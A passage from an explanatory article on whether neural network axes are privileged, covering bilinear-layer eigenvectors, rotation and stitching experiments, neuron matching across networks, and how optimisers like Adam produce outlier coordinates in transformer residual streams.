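Each term is the squared component of the input along one eigenvector, multiplied by a fixed number. The sum is exact and has no cross terms between eigenvectors. A quadratic function can be written as a sum of products in many ways, and the neurons and the eigenvectors give two of them. The GELU theorem above rules out a similar change of directions for ordinary GELU neurons.

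A single neuron that multiplies two features a and b shows what this does to the units. The output is

ab = ½((a + b)/√2)² − ½((a − b)/√2)²,

so the eigenvectors lie along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The neuron reads each feature separately, while both eigenvectors mix them. The exact units are therefore not always easier to interpret than the neurons, and Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors need not correspond to single features. Each output direction also has its own eigenvectors, whereas all outputs share the same neurons. If we rotate x, the eigenvectors rotate with it. If we stretch x unevenly, we generally get different ones, because they have to be perpendicular.

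### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one bilinear layer, which reached about 98% accuracy. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large, and many of the corresponding eigenvectors looked like strokes of that digit when projected back onto the image. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Across training runs, the most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The strokes were clean only when the researchers added noise to the training images. Without noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels. This revealed overfitting that the researchers could exploit to make the model misclassify digits.

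For language models, the researchers took meaningful output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one example, which they chose by hand, an SAE feature in a small model trained on children's stories was active on words such as "not" and made positive words such as "good" more likely. Its matrix Q had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, much like the matrix for the product ab, where a is negation and b is negative sentiment. The feature therefore becomes strongly active only when both are present. Predictions from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

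In three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most SAE features on the inputs where the feature was active. But this result depends on the SAE as well as the model's weights. In a separate experiment, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The method analyses the layer's weights without data, but the SAE still learns the output directions from data.

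Bilinear layers appear to perform almost as well as layers with SiLU gates. In a six-layer story model, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SiLU gates after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the gap narrowed to 1.337 versus 1.336 because the bilinear model ran faster.

Further training can also make an existing gated model bilinear. The gate function x·sigmoid(βx) is SiLU at β = 1 and the linear function x/2 at β = 0. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of training, then trained the model on 280 million more. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy given the same amount of training without the change. The eigenvectors of the converted model describe its new weights exactly but may not describe how the original TinyLlama computed its outputs.

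## Rotation tests on trained networks

Researchers can test an existing network more directly by rotating one of its layers than by changing its activation function, which requires training a new network or retraining the old one. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so any effect must come from the orientation of the axes. Researchers have measured how well the network works afterwards, how many of its axes match recognisable concepts, and how closely its axes match those of another network. Most of these experiments used image classifiers with ReLU.

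### Retraining around a rotated layer

Rotating the pre-activations is the informative test, because the next matrix can undo any rotation applied after the activation function. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey and colleagues ran this test on a five-layer convolutional network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Each layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, and the values from one filter form a channel. Channels play the role of neurons here, so the rotation mixes the channels in the same way at every position.

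Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer's pre-activations by changing its weights and biases, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and retrained the later layers for as long as the original training. In one version, they reordered the channels at random and multiplied each by a random positive factor. The next layer can cancel this change because it belongs to ReLU's intertwiner group. In the other version, they applied a random rotation, which the next layer cannot cancel on every input. The network's original accuracy was about 87%. Over ten trials, reordering and rescaling reduced it far less than rotation did.

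Brown and colleagues (2023) took a network of the same design with 92% accuracy, rotated its first layer, froze it and retrained the rest. They then did the same for each later layer in turn, retraining only the layers above it. For comparison, they left the early layers at their random initial weights and trained only the later ones. Rotating the layers raised the error about as much as leaving them untrained. Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers.

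A rotated layer keeps much of what it has learned, because rotation preserves the distance between the pre-activations of any two images. It changes only the boundaries where ReLU switches between zero and nonzero output. Yet with those boundaries in the wrong places, the later layers gained little from the preserved distances.

The early layers tolerated rotation better, but this doesn't show that their axes are arbitrary. Brown and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had replaced the early layers of image networks with random features with little loss in performance. Later layers may not need well-trained features from the early ones.

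A large drop in accuracy after a rotation doesn't show that each neuron carries one feature, because a rotation would also destroy an arrangement in which each feature uses a small set of neurons, as in some of the small ReLU networks. The experiments show that a trained layer's axes, taken together, work much better than random ones. They don't establish how large the drop in accuracy would be in a language model with GELU, where the axes matter less if pre-activations stay close to zero.

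### Counting interpretable directions

Early evidence on whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions was mixed. According to Godfrey and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that many different projections of a layer's activations appeared coherent, so random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method that replaced such impressions with a count.

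1. Run the network on images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to various colours, textures, objects and scenes.
2. For one channel, mark the places where its activation is among its highest 0.5% over all the images.
3. Compare these places with the pixels marked for each concept, by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Count the channel as a detector of the concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

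The threshold is low. Two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of each area's pixels, so a "detector" can miss most of its concept and respond to much else.

Bau and colleagues applied the count to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and to rotated versions of that layer. They drew a random rotation Q and used its fractional powers Q^α, which go smoothly from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The number of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. This result contradicts the earlier impression that all directions are equally meaningful, but it doesn't explain why the number fell.

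Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the activation function was responsible by comparing three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first, ResNet-50, consists of blocks that add their result to their input and apply a ReLU to the sum. The second is a ResNet-50 trained without this final ReLU, and it reached 76.1% accuracy. The third, ConvNeXt, is a newer design that has no activation function after the addition.

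| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| modified ResNet-50 | none | about the same number |
| ConvNeXt | none | more |

Without the ReLU, the neurons' advantage disappeared, as expected from the algebra. This is the most direct evidence from large trained networks that the activation function makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

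The comparison is imperfect because the two networks without the ReLU started with far fewer interpretable units, which left less room for a decline. We would also expect a low starting point if their coordinates were no better than random mixtures. The researchers trained the modified network themselves but downloaded the other two already trained, so some of the difference between the two ResNets could come from the training recipe.

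The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. Godfrey and colleagues call it surprising, and they saw a similar increase in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet. This may happen because the method counts units rather than distinct concepts. If the strongest direction in a layer follows a common concept such as sky, a random rotation gives every axis a share of that direction. Many rotated axes could then pass the test for sky, which would raise the count without making the layer easier to understand.

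The most recent evidence for language models comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They examined 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, testing linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an invented word has the right form, and how pleasant a word is. For each property, they found the single coordinate that correlated most strongly with it on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on the rest. As they rotated the representation, the correlation declined for all five groups of properties.

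They also searched for the rotation that best matched axes to targets. The models' own axes matched much less well, so the researchers call them "partially canonical". They measured each layer's hidden state, which in a transformer is normally the residual stream rather than the MLP activations. Their result is evidence that coordinates in language models differ from random directions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of GELU or SiLU.

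### Pairing the neurons of two networks

If the task and the activation function together determined every neuron, two networks trained from different random weights would have the same neurons in a different order. To test this, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and pair up neurons with similar activations.

The simplest way to compare two networks neuron by neuron is to pair each neuron in one with the most similar neuron in the other, but this can give misleading results. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has six neurons that copy those of X and Y. Every neuron in X and Y then has a perfect match in Z, so both networks look identical to Z, even though they are completely different from each other.

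Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, avoid this by giving all neurons within a network equal weight. Their score is

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where xᵢ lists the activations of neuron i on all the inputs, and Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the weight given to pairing it with neuron j of the other network. With N_x and N_y neurons in the two networks, the weights of each neuron must add up to 1/N_x in the first and 1/N_y in the second. In the example, Z now gets a score of 0.5 with each of the smaller networks. For two networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

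Khosla and Williams applied increasingly large rotations to one network of each pair. In both early and late layers, the score was highest with the original axes and declined gradually as the rotation increased. This held for two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two architectures, and for networks trained on two different image collections. The effect is visible in the first layer of AlexNet, where many of the 64 filters detect edges but little sign of edge detectors remains after a random rotation.

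In deeper layers, part of the decline could occur even without matching neurons. ReLU activations are never negative, and some images may activate most of a layer more strongly than others do. Suppose this overall level accounts for 20% of each neuron's variance in both networks, and the networks have nothing else in common. Every neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.2 with every neuron in the other, so the average correlation is 0.2 for any pairing. After a random rotation, about half the axes rise with the overall level and half fall, so the average drops to about zero. Subtracting each image's average activation before the comparison would show how much this effect contributes to the decline.

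De Varda and colleagues matched coordinates by the absolute size of their correlation, which avoids this problem with signs. They compared the small language model Pythia-160M with the other models on 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The gap is small, but it was positive in all 12 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be chance. Most of the alignment survived the rotation, so it did not depend on the particular axes. A second copy of Pythia-160M with different random starting weights matched better, at 0.30, but lost about as much from rotation as the other models.

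### Networks that match less after training

Brown and colleagues also looked for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons, and reached a more negative conclusion. Their measure, permutation correlation, is the largest total covariance that any reordering of one network's neurons can achieve with the other's:

max over permutations p of Σᵢ Cov(X¹ᵢ, X²ₚ₍ᵢ₎).

For normalised activations and equally large networks, this is essentially the same quantity as the soft matching score.

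The correlation stayed nearly constant and far below 1 in image classifiers ranging from the standard ResNet20 to a version 32 times as wide. It would have approached 1 if networks converged on the same neurons as they got wider. It was also lower for two trained networks than for two networks with random weights, except in the narrowest networks.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with rotated versions of itself, while Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. Trained neurons can match better than random mixtures of those neurons and still match worse than untrained neurons. Untrained neurons probably match better because they respond to a few simple properties of an image, such as brightness, so it is easy to find a close partner for each. Training makes neurons more varied and so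 harder to pair. The decline in correlation is evidence against the idea that training leads every network to the same features, but it doesn't mean that training moves features away from the neurons.

Brown and colleagues also explained an earlier result that had suggested otherwise. Other researchers had reordered the neurons of one network to match another's, then mixed the two networks' weights in various proportions. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mixtures had an error less than two percentage points above that of the original networks. This seemed to show that wide networks have the same neurons in different orders.

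But Brown and colleagues found that mixtures also improved with width without any reordering of the neurons. The same happened when they averaged a trained network with random weights of the same size. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise well, and the other network's weights can act as noise. A mixture that performs well is therefore poor evidence that the two networks' neurons match.

### Stitching one network onto another

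Correlations weight all neurons equally, whether or not the later layers depend on them. Stitching instead measures how well two networks' representations match by the effect on accuracy. Researchers take the early layers of one trained network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train only a small layer to connect them.

Godfrey and colleagues stitched together 32 pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, each about 91% accurate. The stitched networks nearly matched the originals when the connecting layer was an unrestricted matrix. When the connecting layer could only reorder the neurons and rescale them by non-negative factors, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at every activation layer except one.

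That is a small loss for such a restricted connection. In a layer with 512 channels, a full matrix has 262,144 free parameters, while the restricted one has 512 scaling factors and an ordering of the channels. Godfrey and colleagues also tried low-rank matrices, which can mix channels but pass on only a few combinations of them. These did considerably worse, even though a rank-one matrix already has 1,023 free parameters, about twice the number of scaling factors. We would not expect reordering to work this well if the axes of the two networks were unrelated.

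On the other hand, the gap between the restricted and the unrestricted connection shows that the networks don't just have the same neurons in a different order. The test is also somewhat lenient, because the scaling factors could shrink to zero during training, letting the connecting layer switch off neurons that had no good match. In other networks, the penalties were often larger. For ResNet20, they increased in later layers and were generally higher inside residual blocks than between them.

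If the activation function determines which axes correspond, reordering should work less well where there is none. Godfrey and colleagues found large penalties when they stitched small vision transformers at the outputs of their blocks, which have no activation function. They also trained ResNet20 with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope, and found similar penalties for all slopes below 1, the value at which the function becomes linear. They considered this result hard to interpret because accuracy fell from 89% to 73% at a slope of 0.9 and to 42% at 1.

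### A privileged basis need not be unique

The retraining experiments show that a network depends on its own axes, and the pairing experiments show that another network can do the same task with different axes. A small example illustrates how both can be true.

Suppose a layer passes on two features through four ReLU neurons with pre-activations u, −u, v and −v, as in the worked example. Any two perpendicular directions u and v in the plane of the features will work. One training run might end with u and v along the features, and another with both rotated by 30 degrees. The two networks would compute the same function but have no neurons in common.

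Randomly rotating the four pre-activations of either network almost certainly breaks up the pairs, so the neurons' creases no longer cancel and no output weights can restore the original function. Each network would therefore fail the rotation test, even though training could have produced any of a continuous range of equally good sets of neurons. Testing one network can show that its basis is privileged, but finding out whether that basis is unique requires comparing the network with others.

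A network's data can also single out axes, independently of its activation function. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, study networks that reach the lowest possible loss on unlimited data and therefore compute the same outputs. They prove that if the later layers nearly preserve distances, the networks' representations in a given hidden layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with a small error. Intuitively, the distances between outputs then determine the distances between hidden vectors, and two sets of points with the same distances can differ only by such a motion.

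This leaves the directions of the axes undetermined. To determine them, Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. They prove that it reduces the remaining difference between the networks to the order and signs of the axes, again with a small error. In experiments on existing pretrained models, the method could resolve the linear differences. Separately trained networks can therefore share a preferred set of axes that comes from the statistics of their representations and need not match the neurons.

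Sharing early layers can also make networks use more similar bases. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly in ConvNeXt models and vision transformers. This could help researchers study the same neurons across several training runs. It also suggests that arbitrary differences in early layers can influence which axes the later layers use.

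### When a hard task might force neurons to match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proposes that networks have less freedom to choose their neurons when the task is hard and the network has no neurons to spare. Its first theorem derives strong alignment between two networks from weak alignment. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if multiplying A's pre-activations by a matrix and adding a constant gives B's. They are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, up to a scaling factor for ReLU.

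Suppose two ReLU networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at two successive layers. The map from A to B cannot add or remove the creases that ReLU puts in the second layer's pre-activations. Each neuron in A that causes a visible crease must therefore have a counterpart in B that switches on for the same inputs, and their pre-activations can differ only by a factor.

Yamins and Nayebi call a neuron "used" if the data cross its switching point and this has a non-linear effect on the next layer. If the layer in A has d neurons, the theorem guarantees that

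share of A's neurons with a match ≥ m/d,

where m is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the same design could do the task equally well. For example, if a layer has 512 neurons and the task requires at least 128 used ones, at least a quarter of the neurons must match. The four-neuron example above is no exception, because the creases cancel within each pair and so none of its neurons counts as used.

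A second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer. If no layer contains redundant neurons, the match between the two networks then extends backwards one layer at a time, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Both theorems have approximate versions, in which small differences between the networks allow a limited number of mismatched neurons.

It is unclear how often real networks meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d may well be moderate or high, since larger language models keep improving and so presumably use their extra neurons. But they have not measured it, and they leave open whether trained networks are free of redundant neurons and whether training tends to produce the exceptional cases. The low permutation correlations Brown and colleagues found suggest that ordinary image classifiers are far from the ideal.

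*Contravariance Theory* also describes a comparison by Thobani and colleagues of AlexNet-like networks trained from different random weights. Linear maps predicted one network's pre-activations from another's quite well, but did much worse for the activations after each ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the network uses its non-linearities. However, if the neurons matched one to one up to positive factors, ReLU would preserve the match and the linear similarity would not drop. The neurons of these networks therefore seem to match only in part.

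For transformers, the argument applies to MLP neurons but not to residual stream coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues did not find privileged axes in vision transformers in 2025, since comparing those coordinates would miss any matching neurons inside the MLPs. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found in the hidden states of language models must have another cause.

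### Specialised coordinates without an activation function

Vision transformers do not always give negative results. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used networks to predict a person's brain activity, recorded by a scanner as they looked at photographs. They fitted a linear regression on all of a layer's coordinates, selected the coordinates with the largest weights, and refitted the regression on those alone. Rotating the layer doesn't affect a prediction from all the coordinates, but it can change how well a small subset predicts.

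Each network scored 0 if its own coordinates did no better than randomly rotated ones, and 1 if they did as well as the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. Some vision transformers reached 1, even though their layer outputs have no activation function. For the same architecture, the score was higher when the network learned from captioned or unlabelled images than when it learned to classify labelled ones.

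The brain data came from one person, so the size of the effect might differ in other people. The score can also be high even if the coordinates have no recognisable meanings. If a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, a small subset can carry most of the information the regression uses, and a random rotation would spread that information over all the axes. Robinson and Bonner mention unusually large coordinates in transformers and consider the optimiser a leading explanation for such specialisation.

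De Varda and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in language models, using brain recordings from people reading sentences. They predicted the activity of each small region in the brain's language areas from the model coordinate that matched it best. A full random rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and it fell in all 12 models.

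These findings mean that when a layer's own axes do better than rotated ones, the activation function is only one possible cause. Removing the ReLU, as Godfrey and colleagues did, provides more specific evidence. The original coordinates had no advantage in their modified ResNet or in ConvNeXt, but this may not hold for transformers.

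## Why coordinates of the residual stream also stand out

In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far larger than the rest. This is unexpected, because no elementwise activation function acts on the stream to make its coordinates more special than any other directions in it. An MLP applies its activation function before adding its output to the stream.

### Rotating the whole stream

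The substitution that rotated the linear network also works for the residual stream of a transformer without normalisation. It uses an orthogonal matrix R and requires two changes to the transformer.

1. Multiply everything that layers write to the stream by R. For example, W_out becomes RW_out.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. For example, W_in becomes W_inRᵀ.

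The stream now starts at Rx instead of x. The first MLP computes W_inRᵀRx + b = W_inx + b, so its neurons have the same activations as before, and it writes Rm instead of m. The stream then holds Rx + Rm = R(x + m), and the same argument applies to the next layer. The last matrix, the unembedding, reads the final vector and gives each possible next token the same score as before. GELU doesn't prevent this, because no activation function comes between R and the Rᵀ that cancels it.

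Real transformers also normalise the vector that each layer reads, often with LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and γ and β are learned vectors. Two parts of this depend on the axes. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along (1, 1, …, 1), which singles out that one direction. The gains in γ multiply each coordinate by its own number, which singles out the axes themselves. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, omits the mean and β but keeps the gains.

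So we have to rewrite a model with LayerNorm before we can rotate it. We can merge the gains and β into the linear layer that reads the normalised vector. If every layer discards the mean when it reads the stream, we can also subtract the mean from everything that layers write to the stream. LayerNorm then only divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The rewritten model therefore has rotated versions that compute the same function.

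### A few coordinates with very large values

Researchers have reported "outlier dimensions" in the residual stream since 2021. These dimensions are unexpected if features have random directions, because each feature is then spread thinly over all the coordinates and no coordinate should stand out. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), removing these dimensions significantly lowers a model's performance.

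Elhage and colleagues studied the question in 2023, after Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They called a value an outlier if its magnitude was above 6, and counted the coordinates that had at least one outlier over about 131,000 tokens. The count increased with depth, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates.

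A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which is larger when extreme values are more common:

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

The means run over the coordinates of one token's vector, and the result is then averaged over many tokens. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescale the vector. A sum of features with random directions therefore has normally distributed coordinates, whatever the features' strengths, and its kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A single coordinate at 20 times the standard deviation of the other 1,279 would raise the kurtosis to about 74.

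The model's kurtosis was far above 3. After a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3.

A high kurtosis can show that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they are ordinary, since features along the axes might have normally distributed strengths. Even a high kurtosis does not show that the coordinates mean anything. A coordinate with the same huge value on every token would raise the kurtosis without distinguishing one input from another.

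An outlier needs both a strong direction in the data and an axis close to that direction. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) uses an identity that helps to separate these two conditions. Let each row of X be the stream vector for one token. The squared entries of XᵀX, which compares coordinates, have the same sum as the squared entries of XXᵀ, which compares tokens. A rotation preserves the dot products between tokens, so it doesn't change this sum. It can only shift the sum between the diagonal entries of XᵀX, which hold the sizes of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries, which hold the relations between coordinates.

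In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar vectors across tokens, with an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. Vectors this similar share a strong direction, which explains why some values are large but not why those values line up with the axes.

### What the 2023 experiments ruled out

Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm. They trained a model whose normalisation did not subtract the mean and had only one learned scale for the whole vector, so the normalisation worked identically in any rotated basis. The model performed as well as one with standard LayerNorm, but the kurtosis of its activations was similar or higher.

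Another candidate explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding a small feature to a large one in the same coordinate can lose detail. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, the researchers used the substitution above to rotate the trained model with the new normalisation. The loss, originally about 3.02, changed by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds, so the trained model did not need its outliers to lie along axes.

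Rounding could still affect the gradients during training. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used a single rotation for all layers, while the other used a separate rotation for every read from the stream and every write to it.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where an MLP reads the rotated vector |
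|---|---|---|
| original | far above 3 | – |
| shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| independent rotations | about 3 | slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

Both new models learned as well as the original. With exact arithmetic, the model with the shared rotation had to match the original, because when every layer reads and writes through the same rotation, the vectors that the layers see follow the same equations as the original stream, and the weights receive the same gradients. So this run tests only whether rounding causes the outliers. It is strong evidence against that explanation, because the outliers still formed when the model added up its vectors in a different basis.

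In the run with independent rotations, the layers could compute the same functions as before, but large outliers did not form. A single layer apparently slightly favors its own axes, and the effect becomes large only when all layers use the same axes.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

What remained was the optimiser, Adam. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

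−η·m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of weights with large gradients.

Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 4. On the first step, m/√v is 1 for both, so Adam changes them by equal amounts, while plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradients become 5 and 0. Adam now changes only the first weight, so its step lies along the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. Each row of W_out belongs to one coordinate of the stream, so Adam can make the stream's coordinates matter in training even though the function doesn't depend on them.

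*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) confirms that Adam uses the axes. Rotating the weights during training made Adam perform worse, and rotations that mixed more weights hurt performance more. The rotations in the 2023 study did not hurt performance, but they left the neuron axes inside each MLP unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was the cause because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation they knew of that their experiments had not ruled out. They could not rule out a mechanism that nobody had identified.

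### Training with other optimisers

Another test is to train the same model with different optimisers, as Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) did in *From Attention to Activation* with a GPT-2 model of 130 million parameters. In the table, SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches of data, and RMSProp rescales each weight's step much as Adam does. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

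| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one scale | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one scale | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one scale | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
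| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | modified | 381 | 26.7 |

SGD learns more slowly, so those two models trained eight times longer than the others. OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, is a better control. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the step back. It still rescales steps, but along random directions instead of individual weights. OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam's perplexity in the same number of steps, so slower or poorer learning cannot explain its low kurtosis. This result is the clearest evidence that the axes of Adam's rescaling contribute to the outliers.

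The last three rows show that Adam is not the only possible cause. Outliers returned under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain. We can merge these gains into the next matrix after training, but during training each gain is a parameter tied to one axis. Elhage and colleagues had removed the gains and kept Adam, and outliers still formed, so removing only one of the two is not enough.

The remaining row concerns attention. In an ordinary attention layer, the weights a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even if none of those tokens is relevant. Much of the weight then goes to the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1. In longer runs of the same GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam with ordinary attention had a kurtosis of 446 on the first token and 20 on the others, compared with 515 and 142 for Adam.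 In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam made almost no difference unless Kaul and colleagues also modified the attention.

This is puzzling because attention assigns weights to tokens, not to coordinates of the residual stream. Ordinary attention could produce a very long vector, but the rotation symmetry gives no reason for that vector to lie near an axis. Something else in those training runs must still have depended on the axes.

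He et al. also found that the optimiser and the normalisation jointly affect how much coordinates stand out. They used a different kurtosis, computed from the typical size of each coordinate over many tokens. It equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a model with 125 million parameters and LayerNorm, it ranged from 26 to 61 under four settings of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It fell to 5.1 with SOAP, an optimiser that applies AdamW's rule along directions it learns from the gradients. An architecture without the usual normalisation layers gave values between 3.6 and 12 with AdamW and 1.2 with SOAP.

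They also weakened the rescaling directly by raising ε. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but the model learned much more slowly.

Muon, a newer optimiser, has no preferred axes. If the gradient of a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ. When the residual stream is rotated by R, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes RUΣVᵀ and the step becomes RUVᵀ, so the step rotates with the stream.

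Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared Muon with Adam in models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They reported excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, so the expected value without outliers is 0. It was 1,819 with Adam and still 361 when Muon trained all the weights. It dropped to 0.04 only with their full recipe, which has three parts:

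- Muon for most of the weights, with Adam kept for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the stream
- normalisation with a single scale
- a learned matrix that spreads large values in the embeddings over many coordinates

Runs with only part of this recipe gave values between 67 and 1,575. The full recipe performed almost as well as Adam, with an average benchmark score of 41.4 compared with 41.5. Models trained with the full recipe still concentrated their attention on particular tokens, so this concentration doesn't have to produce outliers.

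Some optimisers that avoid the weight axes still produce large outliers. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and compared the largest coordinate of each vector with the median one. The ratio was lowest with Muon, as expected, but highest with Shampoo, which also works along learned directions. A Shampoo-like method had reduced outliers in the study by He and colleagues. The two studies used different architectures and measured different layers, so it is hard to say why they disagree. In *Beyond Outliers*, larger learning rates raised the ratio with every optimiser.

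The choice of optimiser may matter less late in a model's development. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in fine-tuning and in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs. The differences in kurtosis were small, and Muon had lower kurtosis on four benchmarks but not on all.

### Do MLP neurons pass their axes on to the stream?

Outliers are unusually large values, but the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the stream's own axes concerns the content of those axes. They excluded the first token, and the last token when it was punctuation or a special token, because such tokens had enormous vectors that inflated the results. The advantage therefore doesn't come simply from the most extreme values.

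The coordinates of the residual stream also come to stand out mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and training data order, at 29 points in training and for five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original axes matched better than rotated ones by an average of 0.003 in correlation, which could be chance. By the end the difference was 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

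They suggest that the stream might inherit its axes from MLP neurons. Coordinate i of the MLP output is

mᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ,

where Wᵢⱼ is an entry of W_out. If a few large weights dominate this sum, the coordinate mostly follows a few neurons. Those neurons do have a privileged basis, and separately trained networks may share some of them. The coordinate would then have a partner in another network even though no activation function acts on it.

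De Varda and colleagues have not tested this idea. The loss does not favor such concentrated rows in W_out, because rotating the stream would spread out the weights without changing the function. Adam could produce them, since it rescales each entry of W_out separately. If so, the advantage should shrink or disappear in models trained without axis-dependent steps. Park and colleagues have published their models, so researchers could check this without training new ones.

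Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, make a stronger claim about single coordinates. They describe a concept as a set of stream coordinates whose signs agree across words for that concept, and report that these sign patterns detect 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, in four language models. For the average concept, the best single coordinate had a score of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of words. When they replaced every coordinate of the final vector with its sign, the models kept 56–94% of their accuracy at placing the next token among their top five guesses. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced this accuracy to zero.

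These comparisons show that the signs carry a lot of information, but not that the axes are special. If a vector's coordinates are normally distributed, replacing each one with its sign gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.80 (√(2/π)). The signs would therefore preserve much of the vector's direction in a randomly rotated basis too, and shuffling them would destroy it there as well. Comparing against random sets of words doesn't test the choice of axes either, but repeating the analysis after a random rotation would.

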